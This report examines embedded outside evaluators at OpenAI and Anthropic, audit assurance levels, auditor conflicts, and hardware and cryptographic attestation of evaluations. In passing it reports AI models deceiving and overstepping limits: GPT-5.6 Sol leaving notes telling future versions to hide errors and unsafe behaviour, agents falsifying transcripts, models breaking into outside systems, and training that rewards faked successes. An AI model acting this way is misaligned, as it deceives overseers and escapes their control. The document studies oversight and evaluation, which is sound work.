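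| Other limits on publishing | Nothing based on staff conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | Not stated | Nothing about internal-only models | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |
| Disputes | Apollo may say publicly that OpenAI refused to confirm a point | Not stated | OpenAI's contact person, then its executives and a board committee, or the committee directly | Not stated |

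Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of any of these agreements. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves each person Transluce sends and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce's staff can see raw chains of thought, selected tests, OpenAI's safety case documents and a large number of transcripts from earlier training and testing. They can ask for more during the assessment, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides devices and a workspace.

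The rule on internal-only models matters most for the public. An unreleased research model was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. If Transluce found something similar in the unreleased model it examines, it could not publish the result, and the public report would cover only other models. It could report the result to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full, unredacted findings.

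Embedded evaluators may help regulators with whom they have no agreement, because their reports are records that a regulator could request. The European Commission had trouble learning about the 2026 incidents, partly because some of the records it wanted did not exist. OpenAI would hold an unredacted Transluce report and METR and Redwood's 61 pages on monitoring, so the Commission could request either when it checks OpenAI's compliance, but only if it knows what to ask for.

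Apollo's agreement is longer and broader. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an investigation across training, testing and internal deployment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims Apollo will assess. In summary, they are that training did not reward models for subverting human control, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that any reasoning behind it would be detectable.

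For its safety assessment at OpenAI, Apollo is due to receive the relevant code and data sets, records of reinforcement learning runs with the rewards and any available reasoning, and access to query intermediate checkpoints. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, adds that OpenAI may withhold information that is technically hard to provide, creates a security risk or would expose intellectual property.

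The first three claims all say that something did not happen. Like claims that an ability is missing, they are easier to disprove than to prove. An evaluator who sees only part of the evidence can still show that one of them is false, but cannot show that it is true.

Within weeks, the scope of the work was in dispute. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, December 4, 2026) quoted Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, as saying that OpenAI was treating the work as covering "one part of one model's training". Researchers at Nightingale, an AI safety group, thought the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive result. OpenAI's announcement had divided the work into two stages, and Apollo's first report is to be about training, so the scope may widen later. If it doesn't, Apollo will be able to report little about internal use or about whether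 OpenAI could detect subversion.

METR's agreement with OpenAI gives it more control over method than over scope. OpenAI chose the training run and said in a footnote that the work would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October. Within that run, METR may set its own priorities, design and repeat its own experiments, and follow leads without asking OpenAI to approve each step.

Goodfire's role is closest to ordinary contract work. Its researchers will monitor and debug training runs, and OpenAI's staff will see their findings first, although Goodfire will publish as the work goes on. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it is hard to see how an outsider could use it to check OpenAI's claims.

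All four agreements mainly concern alignment and safeguards, so they will add little to what outsiders know about dangerous capabilities. METR's assessment of Claude Opus 5.5 is closer to a capability check. It examined whether the model could speed up AI research and explicitly did not judge its alignment. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that METR was not paid for the work. Anthropic could review and edit the published summary, and METR approved the final text.

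### Anthropic and Accenture

Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work. According to Tom's Guide, Anthropic says embedded evaluators will be able to observe training, speak with staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models.

Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025, and Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the evaluation work. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developers they assess, a standard Accenture would not meet.

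The objection goes beyond fees. A strict credit rating agency risked losing a client, but Accenture could lose both the evaluation contract and its share of the joint business. It also has an interest in Anthropic's products selling well. In Accenture's favour, a large consultancy can supply many more people than a small nonprofit, and lack of staff time was one of the main limits on METR's work at OpenAI.

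Anthropic accepts that the standards for evaluators' access, reporting and funding are not settled. It has been discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money. METR is investigating the incidents in which Claude models got into outside organisations' systems. If the pilots go ahead, readers will be able to compare what a paid partner and an unpaid nonprofit report about the same company.

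Refusing payment does not make an evaluator fully independent. METR took no fee for the Hugging Face investigation, yet it says its need for good relations with companies influenced how it wrote the report. A company that dislikes an unpaid evaluator's findings can decline to invite it back, and METR can do little of this work without an invitation.

### The critics and OpenAI's replies

Sydney Von Arx, the founder of Nightingale, said that the assessors had a narrow view and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports her objection that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. An evaluator with Slack access could learn what worried the engineers during a training run, including concerns they never put in a report.

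OpenAI also keeps a list of employees whom Apollo may interview. If someone who isn't on the list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An engineer who wants to report a colleague's shortcut will therefore expect OpenAI to know before they talk. Von Arx argues that such people are useful because they tell evaluators about problems the evaluators had not thought to ask about.

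In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety. They later said they were worried that the company was retreating from its promise on embedded evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack, so he knew what those investigators had needed. After the November announcement, he wrote that Altman's "employee-like access" now looked like an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to drop quietly. Korbak may have a grievance, and he was interpreting OpenAI's motives, but Transluce's own announcement supports his narrower point that the terms fall short of the promise.

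Whatever OpenAI's reasons were, the dismissals may also have discouraged remaining employees from approaching evaluators, and no access agreement can make up for staff who are afraid to talk.

OpenAI answers that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It says assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list and can ask the company to confirm things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

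OpenAI also has reasons for caution. Reuters, in the report that CNA carried, says AI companies fear that evaluators could take confidential information to rivals. That fear has some basis, since METR has worked inside or alongside four competing developers. OpenAI's requirements that evaluators be screened for conflicts of interest and keep their devices on site protect trade secrets directly. Its requirement to be involved in an uninvited conversation protects them much less, because the evaluators have already agreed to let OpenAI redact confidential material. Unrestricted access to Slack would reveal a great deal of private and commercial information unrelated to safety, so OpenAI can reasonably refuse it, but the company could still open the channels in which staff discuss the training run under review.

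The evaluators who accepted these terms mostly defend them as a beginning. Transluce intends to do a fuller assessment with broader and deeper access in early 2027, although the two sides have not settled the details. UA.News reports that Apollo called its pilot an ambitious first step. In December, however, EconoTimes reported Apollo's view that the limits were too narrow for a credible embedded assessment. These positions are compatible, since an evaluator may think a poor arrangement is better than none. Mowshowitz similarly thinks that OpenAI picked four good partners for valuable work that nobody was forcing it to allow, but that the result does not meet Altman's commitment.

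The value of the work will also depend on what OpenAI does with the findings. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding may achieve little if the results carry little weight in development decisions. Transluce's terms let it take complaints about access and redactions to the board committee, but do not oblige OpenAI to change anything in response to a finding.

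### Why evaluators want to describe their own limits

Apollo accepted a pilot with narrow access partly because OpenAI agreed to let it publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work. Apollo calls this right "meta-transparency" and considers it essential. Readers can take those limitations into account when drawing conclusions from Apollo's report, although the right gives Apollo no additional access.

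Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has tried to subvert its developer's controls. A thorough investigation would detect an attempt 80% of the time and a narrow one 20% of the time, with no false alarms in either case. If the evaluator reports finding nothing, the chance that the model has tried it falls to about 5% after a thorough investigation, but only to about 17% after a narrow one. A reader who doesn't know which kind took place, and thinks each equally likely, would put the chance at about 11%.

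| What the reader knows about the access | Chance of subversion after a clean report |
| --- | --- |
| It was thorough | 5% |
| It was narrow | 17% |
| Nothing | 11% |

When an audit report omits how much access the auditors had, it helps developers that granted little, because their models look safer than the evidence supports, and hurts developers that granted a lot. If readers can't distinguish a thorough audit from a narrow one, developers have little reason to offer the thorough kind, just as sellers in Akerlof's market have little reason to offer good products when buyers can't judge quality.

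The 2026 agreements differ widely in what they let auditors say about redactions. In the July and August monitoring exercise, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose redactions. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR could describe the scope and terms, and it negotiated with OpenAI over how to describe each redaction. Apollo can say how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them, and which questions it could not investigate.

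Apollo's right matters most in staff interviews. An employee may tell an evaluator something important that no document confirms. In contract theory's terms, the evaluator has observed a fact that it cannot verify. Apollo may publish it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo finds independent evidence. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Readers would then know that something was missing but not what, and a regulator with legal powers would know where to start an inquiry.

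The effect of this right still depends on how willing evaluators are to use it. METR's remarks about working relationships suggest that an evaluator hoping for another invitation may describe a restriction gently or decide it was not important enough to mention. Transluce has left itself less room to do this by saying it will publish what access it requested, which requests OpenAI approved or declined, and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

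## Which audit designs have been proposed to make findings reliable?

An evaluator's account of its own limits is most useful when readers can compare it with the limits of other audits. Brundage and colleagues propose a common scale for this, with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that describe how much confidence an audit can justify. Charnock and colleagues' access levels mainly cover what an evaluator may see of a model, while the assurance levels also cover the company's computing hardware, how it makes decisions and how much the auditor has to rely on the company's own claims.

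### Four levels of assurance

| Level | Time and rough cost | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust | What could stay hidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Queries to several versions of one system, with filters on or off; chain of thought; a few internal documents | Most of what the company states | Abilities that take skill to elicit; practices that differ from the documents; any deliberate concealment |
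| AAL-2, moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | Grey-box access to the main systems; samples of training logs and data; safety cases; interviews across departments | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs; careful fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to every model; records of computing use; any process, decision or relevant employee | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Collusion; compromised monitoring or chips |
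| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs, surprise inspections and tests of the hardware, by several separate teams | That well-studied cryptography is sound | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

Brundage and colleagues call AAL-1 the peak of current practice. In December 2025, most evaluators had no more access to a model than an ordinary customer. The few with privileged access mostly ran one-off tests and seldom looked at how the company managed risk. Brundage and colleagues count an early METR review of an Anthropic sabotage report among the first audits to reach AAL-1. They recommend AAL-1 for all frontier AI, and AAL-2 soon for the companies closest to the state of the art.

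An AAL-3 auditor must be able to rule out large secret training runs by the company. This requires a reliable record of how the company's chips have been used, which is hard even for a willing company to produce. The auditor also needs automatic alarms for changes in a model's behaviour, and funding from someone other than the company. An AAL-4 auditor assumes, as arms-control inspectors do, that a rich and determined company is cheating, and needs proof from the hardware itself.

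Brundage and colleagues thought that heavy investment might make AAL-3 possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027. Both dates look optimistic, since in December 2026 OpenAI was still restricting which employees evaluators could interview. The paper calls its cost estimates very uncertain, and they may also be too low, because the investigators of the Hugging Face break-in used about $400,000 of AI credits on seven questions. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that would do these audits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce.

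The higher levels cover the whole company because an accurate finding about one part can be misleading. An auditor may clear the public product while a riskier research model runs internally, as one did before the Hugging Face break-in. Staff may loosen a filter after the test. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still help when other software breaks the request into steps that look harmless. Thieves who copy the model's weights can run it without the public service's filters.

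Wider audits are also harder to do well. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Anka Reuel, a Stanford doctoral candidate who studies evaluation, says that each step from a model to a system to several interacting agents adds sources of variation to the result. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues, in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation*, add that a result at one level may not hold at another. An auditor of a whole company therefore has to test both the parts and how they work together.

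### Auditing a stated claim

Readers also need to know which question an audit answered. In May 2026, OpenAI advised evaluators to state which claim their test was designed to support. In Apollo Research's design for embedded evaluations, published at the end of September, the developer states a safety claim, the evaluator tries to verify or refute it, and the public sees the result.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI defines a safety claim as a specific assertion about a model that evidence can test. The claim should state the risks and conditions it covers, its assumptions and its limits. A developer that writes its own claims can leave out the awkward ones. To address this, Apollo names four claims that it says every safety case must make, the same four it agreed to assess at OpenAI.

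One possible audit finding is that training did not reward subversion. Reinforcement learning makes a behaviour more likely when the grader scores it highly. If the attempts in which a model subverted its developer's controls scored higher on average than its other attempts at the same task, training pushed the model towards subversion on that task. This can happen without anyone intending it. If the task is nearly impossible and the grader can't tell a faked success from a real one, honest attempts score badly and fakes score well.

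Apollo Research has separately proposed "training-run assessments", and its list of what they examine gives most of the evidence the evaluator needs.

| Evidence | What the evaluator does with it | What would count against the claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training tasks and their graders | Looks for ways to score well by cheating | A grader whose records the model can alter |
| Transcripts, with reasoning and scores | Finds subversive attempts and calculates A | Subversive attempts that outscore the others |
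| Examples used for fine-tuning | Checks what behaviour they teach | Examples in which the model conceals an error |
| Checkpoints from different stages | Gives each one the same tests | Subversion that becomes more common during training |
| Records of how staff responded to warnings | Checks whether they removed the cause | A known loophole that stayed open |

Subversive attempts are hard to find when they are rare. Suppose a run contains 10 million attempts and 100 of them are subversive. A random sample of a few thousand would probably contain none of them. An automated detector that read every attempt, caught 80% of the subversive ones and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the rest would flag about 10,080 attempts, of which 80 would be subversive. The evaluator therefore needs the full records, the computing power to search them and people to check what the detector flags. Someone also has to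 measure the detector's error rates. As Chen and colleagues point out, the tools that read transcripts need evaluating themselves.

UA.News reports that OpenAI found that, during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions that advised its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from the user. Such a transcript is a serious warning sign, but an evaluator would still need the scores to show that training had rewarded the behaviour.

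Training records partly avoid the problem of models behaving well when they notice an evaluator, since the records describe what the model did before the evaluator arrived. They are weaker evidence if the model can falsify its transcripts, as some agents did on a small scale in the Hugging Face case, or subvert a control without writing down any reasoning about it. An evaluator who finds nothing can fairly report that a specified search of a specified run found no evidence against the claim, but not that the claim is true of the company's other models.

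### Terms for evaluators and developers

The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. As Brundage and colleagues describe it, payment must not depend on the result, and evaluators must disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer. Transluce will use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI, which decides on every request for more access. A report can therefore follow the standard even when the evaluator had little access.

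OpenAI published its priorities and principles on September 22, 2026. According to Constantin, OpenAI wants several assessors to examine its safety cases, each covering the parts that match its expertise. They would check whether the evidence is sound and whether staff followed the conditions. OpenAI also wants them to test its safeguards with grey-box access and, under realistic conditions, how its agents interact with access controls and sandboxes.

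These priorities cover much of what Brundage and colleagues want at AAL-2. However, OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish. That is sensible for a jailbreak, which criminals could copy from the report. It makes less sense for a finding that training rewarded deception, because a few weeks may not be enough to retrain a model. Either way, the report should describe what the assessor found before the fix, or readers won't learn how often the company's own checks fail.

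METR's October 2026 proposal for assessing alignment sets a more demanding standard, under which assessors would ideally have the same access as an employee who does similar work. The version that OpenAI accepted, which Mowshowitz quotes, covers only one training run.

| Design | Access | Control over the findings | Publication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brundage and colleagues | Depends on the assurance level | The auditor's; the company may correct factual errors | A summary or redacted report for the public, the full report for the board and sometimes regulators |
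| Apollo Research's claims | Whatever evidence the claim needs | The evaluator tries to verify or refute the claim | Public |
| AEF-1 | No fixed depth | Payment cannot depend on the result | Evaluators disclose conflicts of interest |
| OpenAI's principles | Enough to "challenge our assumptions" | Assessors reach their own conclusions | After time for fixes, with redactions on request |
| METR's proposal | What an employee doing similar work would have | METR sets its priorities, in the version OpenAI accepted | OpenAI may remove confidential information, in the same version |

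The designs largely agree that evaluators should reach their own conclusions. They differ more on access, and none gives evaluators the power to demand it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes outside assessment as a way to confirm a company's claims, add an independent method and supplement the company's expertise "where appropriate". Under a voluntary system, the company decides when outside assessment is appropriate.

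### Why findings expire

An audit describes a system on the day of the test, but developers often change their systems afterwards. Updating the model, giving it a new tool or adjusting a filter can make an accurate finding misleading within weeks.

Suppose a company makes a significant change every six weeks on average, at random times. If an auditor makes one instant check a year, the latest finding will describe the system in use only about 12% of the time. Quarterly checks would raise this to 41%. If the auditor starts a three-week review after every change, the review of the current version will be complete about 61% of the time.

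Brundage and colleagues propose matching the timing of checks to how quickly the things being checked change. Auditors would examine governance, security and safety culture once or twice a year. A training run, a release or a serious incident would trigger its own review. Automatic monitoring would cover settings and behaviour that can change daily. Each certificate would name the model version, safeguards and form of release it covers, and would lapse or drop to a lower status after a material change. Similarly, an aviation organisation must seek an amended approval if a change means that it no longer meets the requirements. There is no agreement yet on how large a change to an AI system must be to count as material.

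Advances in elicitation outside the company, such as a better published harness, also have to trigger a review, because the company's own records would not show them.

Sometimes the fault is in the original test. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found three cases in which models had reached real systems through an outside company's test environments. Irregular, the security company that AISI works with, traced the incidents its customers had disclosed to one underlying issue in a single scenario. The article recommends that every test leave a "receipt" so that customers can later check whether a faulty configuration affected their results. Regulators who rely on test scores need these receipts as much as customers do, because they cannot withdraw a clearance if nobody knows which tests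 were faulty.

### Who pays, and who chooses?

An auditor that the developer pays has the same reason to be lenient as a credit rating agency, even when its fee does not depend on the result. Brundage and colleagues want the field to make progress towards other payment models by the end of 2026, before this arrangement becomes entrenched.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to avoid relying heavily on one client. In other fields, a common warning threshold is 10% or 15% of a firm's fees coming from a single client. If all its clients paid the same, an auditor would need at least seven to keep each below 15%, and at least eleven to keep each below 10%. A specialist in frontier AI would struggle to find that many, so they suggest that the limit may have to be higher. An auditor could also take work from smaller AI companies. Selling consultancy to the developers it audits would bring in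 money, but would create a new conflict of interest.

Individual auditors can also have conflicts of interest. An auditor who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to be lenient, and one who has just left may be judging former colleagues. Accounting addresses this with cooling-off periods, during which people may not move between an audit firm and its client. A long cooling-off period in AI would exclude many of the few people who understand frontier models, so Brundage and colleagues propose letting recent employees do narrow technical work under a lead auditor who has no such ties.

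Many of these experts also own shares in AI developers, and those who have left a private company may be unable to sell quickly. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit and require other team members to disclose theirs. Apollo Research's own rules go further and exclude anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it.

A company can still approach several auditors and hire the most lenient, a practice known as auditor shopping. Standard contract terms would help, because the company could no longer bargain for less access or more redactions. Requiring the lead auditor to sign the findings may also help, since Brundage and colleagues cite evidence that signatures improved financial audits. But a lenient auditor could follow the standard terms and still pass weak models, so somebody has to check the auditors' work.

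### Inspecting the auditors

Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to create an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The US Congress created the PCAOB in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. The AI version would be a nonprofit that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have the final say on its standards.

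Evidence from accounting suggests that inspecting auditors improves their audits. For years, some countries did not let the PCAOB inspect their audit firms, even those that audited companies listed in the US. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared these firms with foreign firms that the PCAOB could inspect. The firms open to inspection more often warned that a client might not survive and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of earnings management. The two groups had not differed before the inspections began, which makes it more likely that inspection caused the improvement.

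Inspection has not made financial audits reliable. More than 20 years after Congress created the PCAOB, its staff reported that in about 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The rate for all audits is probably lower, because inspectors deliberately pick many of the riskier ones.

Auditors have also cheated on inspections. KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, hired a PCAOB employee who brought confidential information about which audits the board planned to inspect. Others leaked more, and KPMG staff reviewed some of those files again before the inspectors saw them. The firm paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. The case supports requiring a cooling-off period for people moving between audit firms and their inspectors, and choosing which audits to inspect at short notice.

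An AI inspectorate could check whether an auditor ran the tests it promised, had enough time and resisted pressure from the developer. Judging whether the tests were good enough would be much harder. Accounting inspectors work from detailed rules about what counts as sufficient evidence, but no such rules exist for showing that an AI model lacks a dangerous ability.

### What a deep audit cannot settle

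The assurance levels rise mostly with the auditor's power to catch a company hiding something. At AAL-4, an auditor could be confident that the developer had told the truth about its models, tests and training runs, but those tests could still have missed a dangerous ability. In the inspection example, full access raised the probability of detection from 0.15 to 0.30, and detection otherwise depended on elicitation and on how the model behaved under test.

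Deeper access, especially the freedom to retrain a model, helps somewhat with these other problems, but the whole field shares some of the uncertainty. Brundage and colleagues accept that even an AAL-3 audit could miss unknown weaknesses in the best available alignment techniques.

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that regulators should make developers state and justify the assumptions behind their tests, such as that the developer has thought of every serious threat, that the test tasks are a fair substitute for the real ones, and that the elicitation was adequate. They concluded that developers could not yet justify many of these assumptions. Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score jumped when its harness changed, which shows that the assumption of adequate elicitation was still weak in 2026.

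Tests for misaligned behaviour face the same difficulty. Redwood Research describes two ways to show that such tests would catch a misaligned model. Evaluators can check whether the model is capable of fooling the tests, or run auditing games on similar models. Redwood argues that neither today's capability evaluations nor auditing games give strong evidence that the tests would work. The blue team's poor record in Taylor and colleagues' game fits that view. An auditor could still report how often its methods find planted flaws, which would give readers a rough idea of how far to trust a clean result.

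Financial auditors who cannot get enough evidence issue a disclaimer, a formal statement that they have no opinion. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to assume the worst when a company refuses access without a good reason. That is fair to a company that is hiding something, but the evidence can be inconclusive even when a company grants full access. Treating a disclaimer as a pass would give developers little reason to pay for better tests, while treating it as a failure could hold back a harmless model until the science improves. Lawmakers would have to choose between these errors, and they might reasonably be stricter about models that could help someone build a biological weapon than about models that could write faulty code.

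## Can hardware and cryptography prove facts about a model without revealing it?

An auditor who suspects a developer of cheating cannot rely on logs and files that the developer controls. Brundage and colleagues' highest assurance levels, which they judged not yet feasible in January 2026, therefore require evidence that the developer could not have faked. Secrecy makes this harder because the developer does not want to hand over its weights, and the auditor does not want to hand over questions that the developer could train its next model on.

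Technical attestation could satisfy both. It is a signed, checkable proof, from hardware or cryptography, that somebody ran a stated computation on a stated model. (A company attestation, such as OpenAI's formal confirmation of what an employee told Apollo Research, is only a written statement.)

### Hashes, sealed chips and zero-knowledge proofs

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, typically 256 bits long. The same file always gives the same string, and changing one number in a model with a trillion parameters gives a completely different string. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. If a developer publishes the hash of its weights, outsiders learn nothing useful about the weights, but the developer cannot later claim that a different model was the original.

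A hash alone does not hide a short secret. If an auditor published the hash of a yes-or-no answer, anyone could hash "yes" and "no" and see which one matched. The auditor can prevent this by adding a long random string to the answer before hashing it.

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is an isolated area of a processor that encrypts its memory so that even the machine's owner should be unable to read or alter what runs inside. When the enclave starts, the chip hashes the software it loads. It can then sign that hash with a secret key designed never to leave the chip. An outsider checks the signature against the manufacturer's public key to learn which program is running on the remote machine.

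A zero-knowledge proof needs no special chip. Whoever ran the computation produces a file that convinces others the result is correct and reveals nothing else about the hidden inputs. Matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a language model's work, shows how it is possible to check a result without redoing the work. Suppose a server multiplies two matrices and reports a wrong last entry, 51 instead of 50:

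A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [5 6; 7 8], claimed C = [19 22; 43 51].

The checker picks a random vector r, say (2, 5), and compares A(Br) with Cr. Br = (40, 54), so A(Br) = (148, 336), but Cr = (148, 341). The second entries differ, so the claim is false. If the checker does the arithmetic modulo a prime number p and picks r at random, a wrong answer passes with probability at most 1/p. For the prime in one of the 2026 systems described below, that probability is less than one in two billion. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, the check takes about 3 million multiplications instead of the billion needed to multiply the matrices directly.

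Real proof systems also check large computations at random points. The prover first commits to its weights and the intermediate numbers of the run, then answers questions about random combinations of them. A hash of the prover's earlier messages determines the questions, so the prover cannot choose its numbers to fit them. Random masking makes the proof zero-knowledge by hiding what the answers would otherwise reveal, though some fast systems omit it.

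### An attested evaluation, step by step

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed an audit around enclaves. Suppose an auditor wants to know how often a model gives harmful answers to 500 secret prompts. The enclave's software hashes both sides' files. If we add a step to their design and have each side publish its hash beforehand, neither can change its file later unnoticed.

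| Step | What it proves | What it assumes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. The developer publishes a hash of the weights | The developer cannot swap the model unnoticed | This is the model that matters |
| 2. The auditor publishes a hash of the prompts, the scoring code and a random string | The auditor cannot change the test after seeing the result | The test is a good one and nobody has leaked it |
| 3. An enclave starts from public software and creates a pair of keys; the chip signs a hash of the software and the public key | Only this program can open files encrypted with that key | The chip has no exploitable flaw, its maker is honest and the software has no serious bug |
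| 4. Both sides check the signature, encrypt their files and send them; the software compares their hashes with the published ones | The enclave holds the promised model and the promised test | Nothing leaks out of the enclave |
| 5. The software runs the test; the chip signs the two hashes and the result, 12 harmful answers out of 500 | This test on this model gave this result | Neither side's code can tamper with the software around it |
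| 6. The signed result goes into a public log and the enclave shuts down, storing nothing | Nobody altered the result afterwards | The log includes the runs whose results the developer disliked |

Anyone can then check the signature and compare the model's hash with the one from step 1, without seeing the weights or the prompts.

The assumption in step 6 is easy to overlook. Suppose a test has a 30% chance of missing a dangerous ability each time it runs. A developer that can run it five times and publish one result has an 83% chance of getting at least one clean result (1 − 0.7⁵). To prevent this, every run would have to be logged when it starts.

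An enclave could solve some of the practical problems that government testers face. The developer would never receive the prompts in readable form, so the European Commission would not need to order the developer to turn off logging. A government could also test the model with classified questions about nuclear weapons without showing them to the developer, if its security officials were willing to send secrets to a chip on somebody else's premises.

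### What sealed hardware costs

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves and tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The enclaves had little memory and could not use a GPU, the type of chip that normally runs large models, so the team compressed the model to 4 bits per weight.

| | Enclave, compressed model | Ordinary processor, compressed model | GPU, 16-bit model |
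| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on general-knowledge questions | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Rate of toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

Running the model in the enclave cost about 48 times as much per token as running it on the GPU. Most of the difference comes from working without a GPU. An ordinary processor cost about 22 times as much as the GPU, and sealing it roughly doubled that. Schnabl and colleagues think a GPU with a sealed mode, such as Nvidia's H100, could cut the overhead to about five times. When they wrote, that mode could not span several GPUs, and a frontier model needs more than one. The prototype is fast enough for multiple-choice questions, but at the same speed per token, one of AISI's 50-million-token hacking runs would take about ten months.

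The accuracy figures matter more for a capability rule. The compressed model scored 7.5 points lower than the original, partly because it also had a shorter context. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, an enclave can compress the model and sign a statement linking the compressed version to the full one, so that others can accept an audit of the compressed version as an approximation of an audit of the full one. The signature proves where the compressed model came from, but not that the two are equally capable. If the developer sells the full version, the attested score may understate what customers can do with it.

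Developers have their own reason to adopt this hardware, which is to protect model weights and customers' data. Anthropic and the security company Irregular have published a joint design for doing this by running models in sealed virtual machines, announced in Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*. Hardware installed for this purpose could also host audits.

### How far zero-knowledge proofs have come

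*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) proposed attested evaluations that need no sealed hardware. The developer runs a benchmark and attaches to each answer a zero-knowledge proof that includes the hash of the weights. The method worked on small classifiers and image models, but the time and storage it needed rose steeply with model size. Proving one inference by a language model with 250,000 parameters, about 32,000 times smaller than Llama-3.1-8B, took 2,781 seconds and required a 219-gigabyte key.

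*DiFR* (2025) cites an extrapolation from zkLLM, a 2024 system, in which proving a 2,000-token reply from a 13-billion-parameter model would take 18 days. The extrapolation multiplies the time for one proof by the number of tokens. In November 2026, *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) described a system that proves the prompt and the whole reply at once.

| System | Model | What the proof covers | Proving time | Are the weights hidden? |
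| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| South and colleagues | 250,000 parameters | One inference | 2,781 seconds | Yes |
| zkLLM | Llama-2, 13 billion | 2,048 tokens | 803 seconds | Yes |
| Solberg's Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds | No |
| Anthropic's FlashProve, as Solberg reports it | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | By default, the one token that follows a 1,024-token text | 223 seconds for 24 texts | Yes |

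Sable generated a proof for a model 130,000 times as large as South and colleagues' in a thirtieth of the time, although on different hardware. Generating a proof took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, depending on the length and number of texts, and cost 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. Proofs for 500 answers of that length would cost about $32, which an auditor could easily afford, and take one GPU about 13 hours. Checking each proof took about 19 seconds on one processor core.

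However, each Sable proof reveals a little about the weights, and about 19,000 proofs would reveal them completely. A developer would reach that number after 38 tests of 500 questions, so the system suits open models or auditors whom the developer already trusts with its weights. FlashProve hides the weights, but its proofs take 71 to 93 times as long as an ordinary deployment needs to read the same text, according to *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026).

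Both systems' proofs also cover a slightly different model from the one most developers run. Language models normally use floating-point arithmetic, in which rounding can change with the hardware or the number of requests the server processes together. A proof needs exact rules, so Solberg replaced the model with an integer version in which every rounding step is fixed. On ordinary text, the integer version's most likely next token matched the original's 86.3% of the time. It scored 81.8% on a broad knowledge test, against 83.2% for the original. A developer would have to serve the integer version to its customers for the proof to apply to the model they use.

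Text length is another obstacle. Sable handled texts of up to 16,384 tokens but ran out of memory at 32,768. AISI tests hacking agents that can use thousands of times as many tokens.

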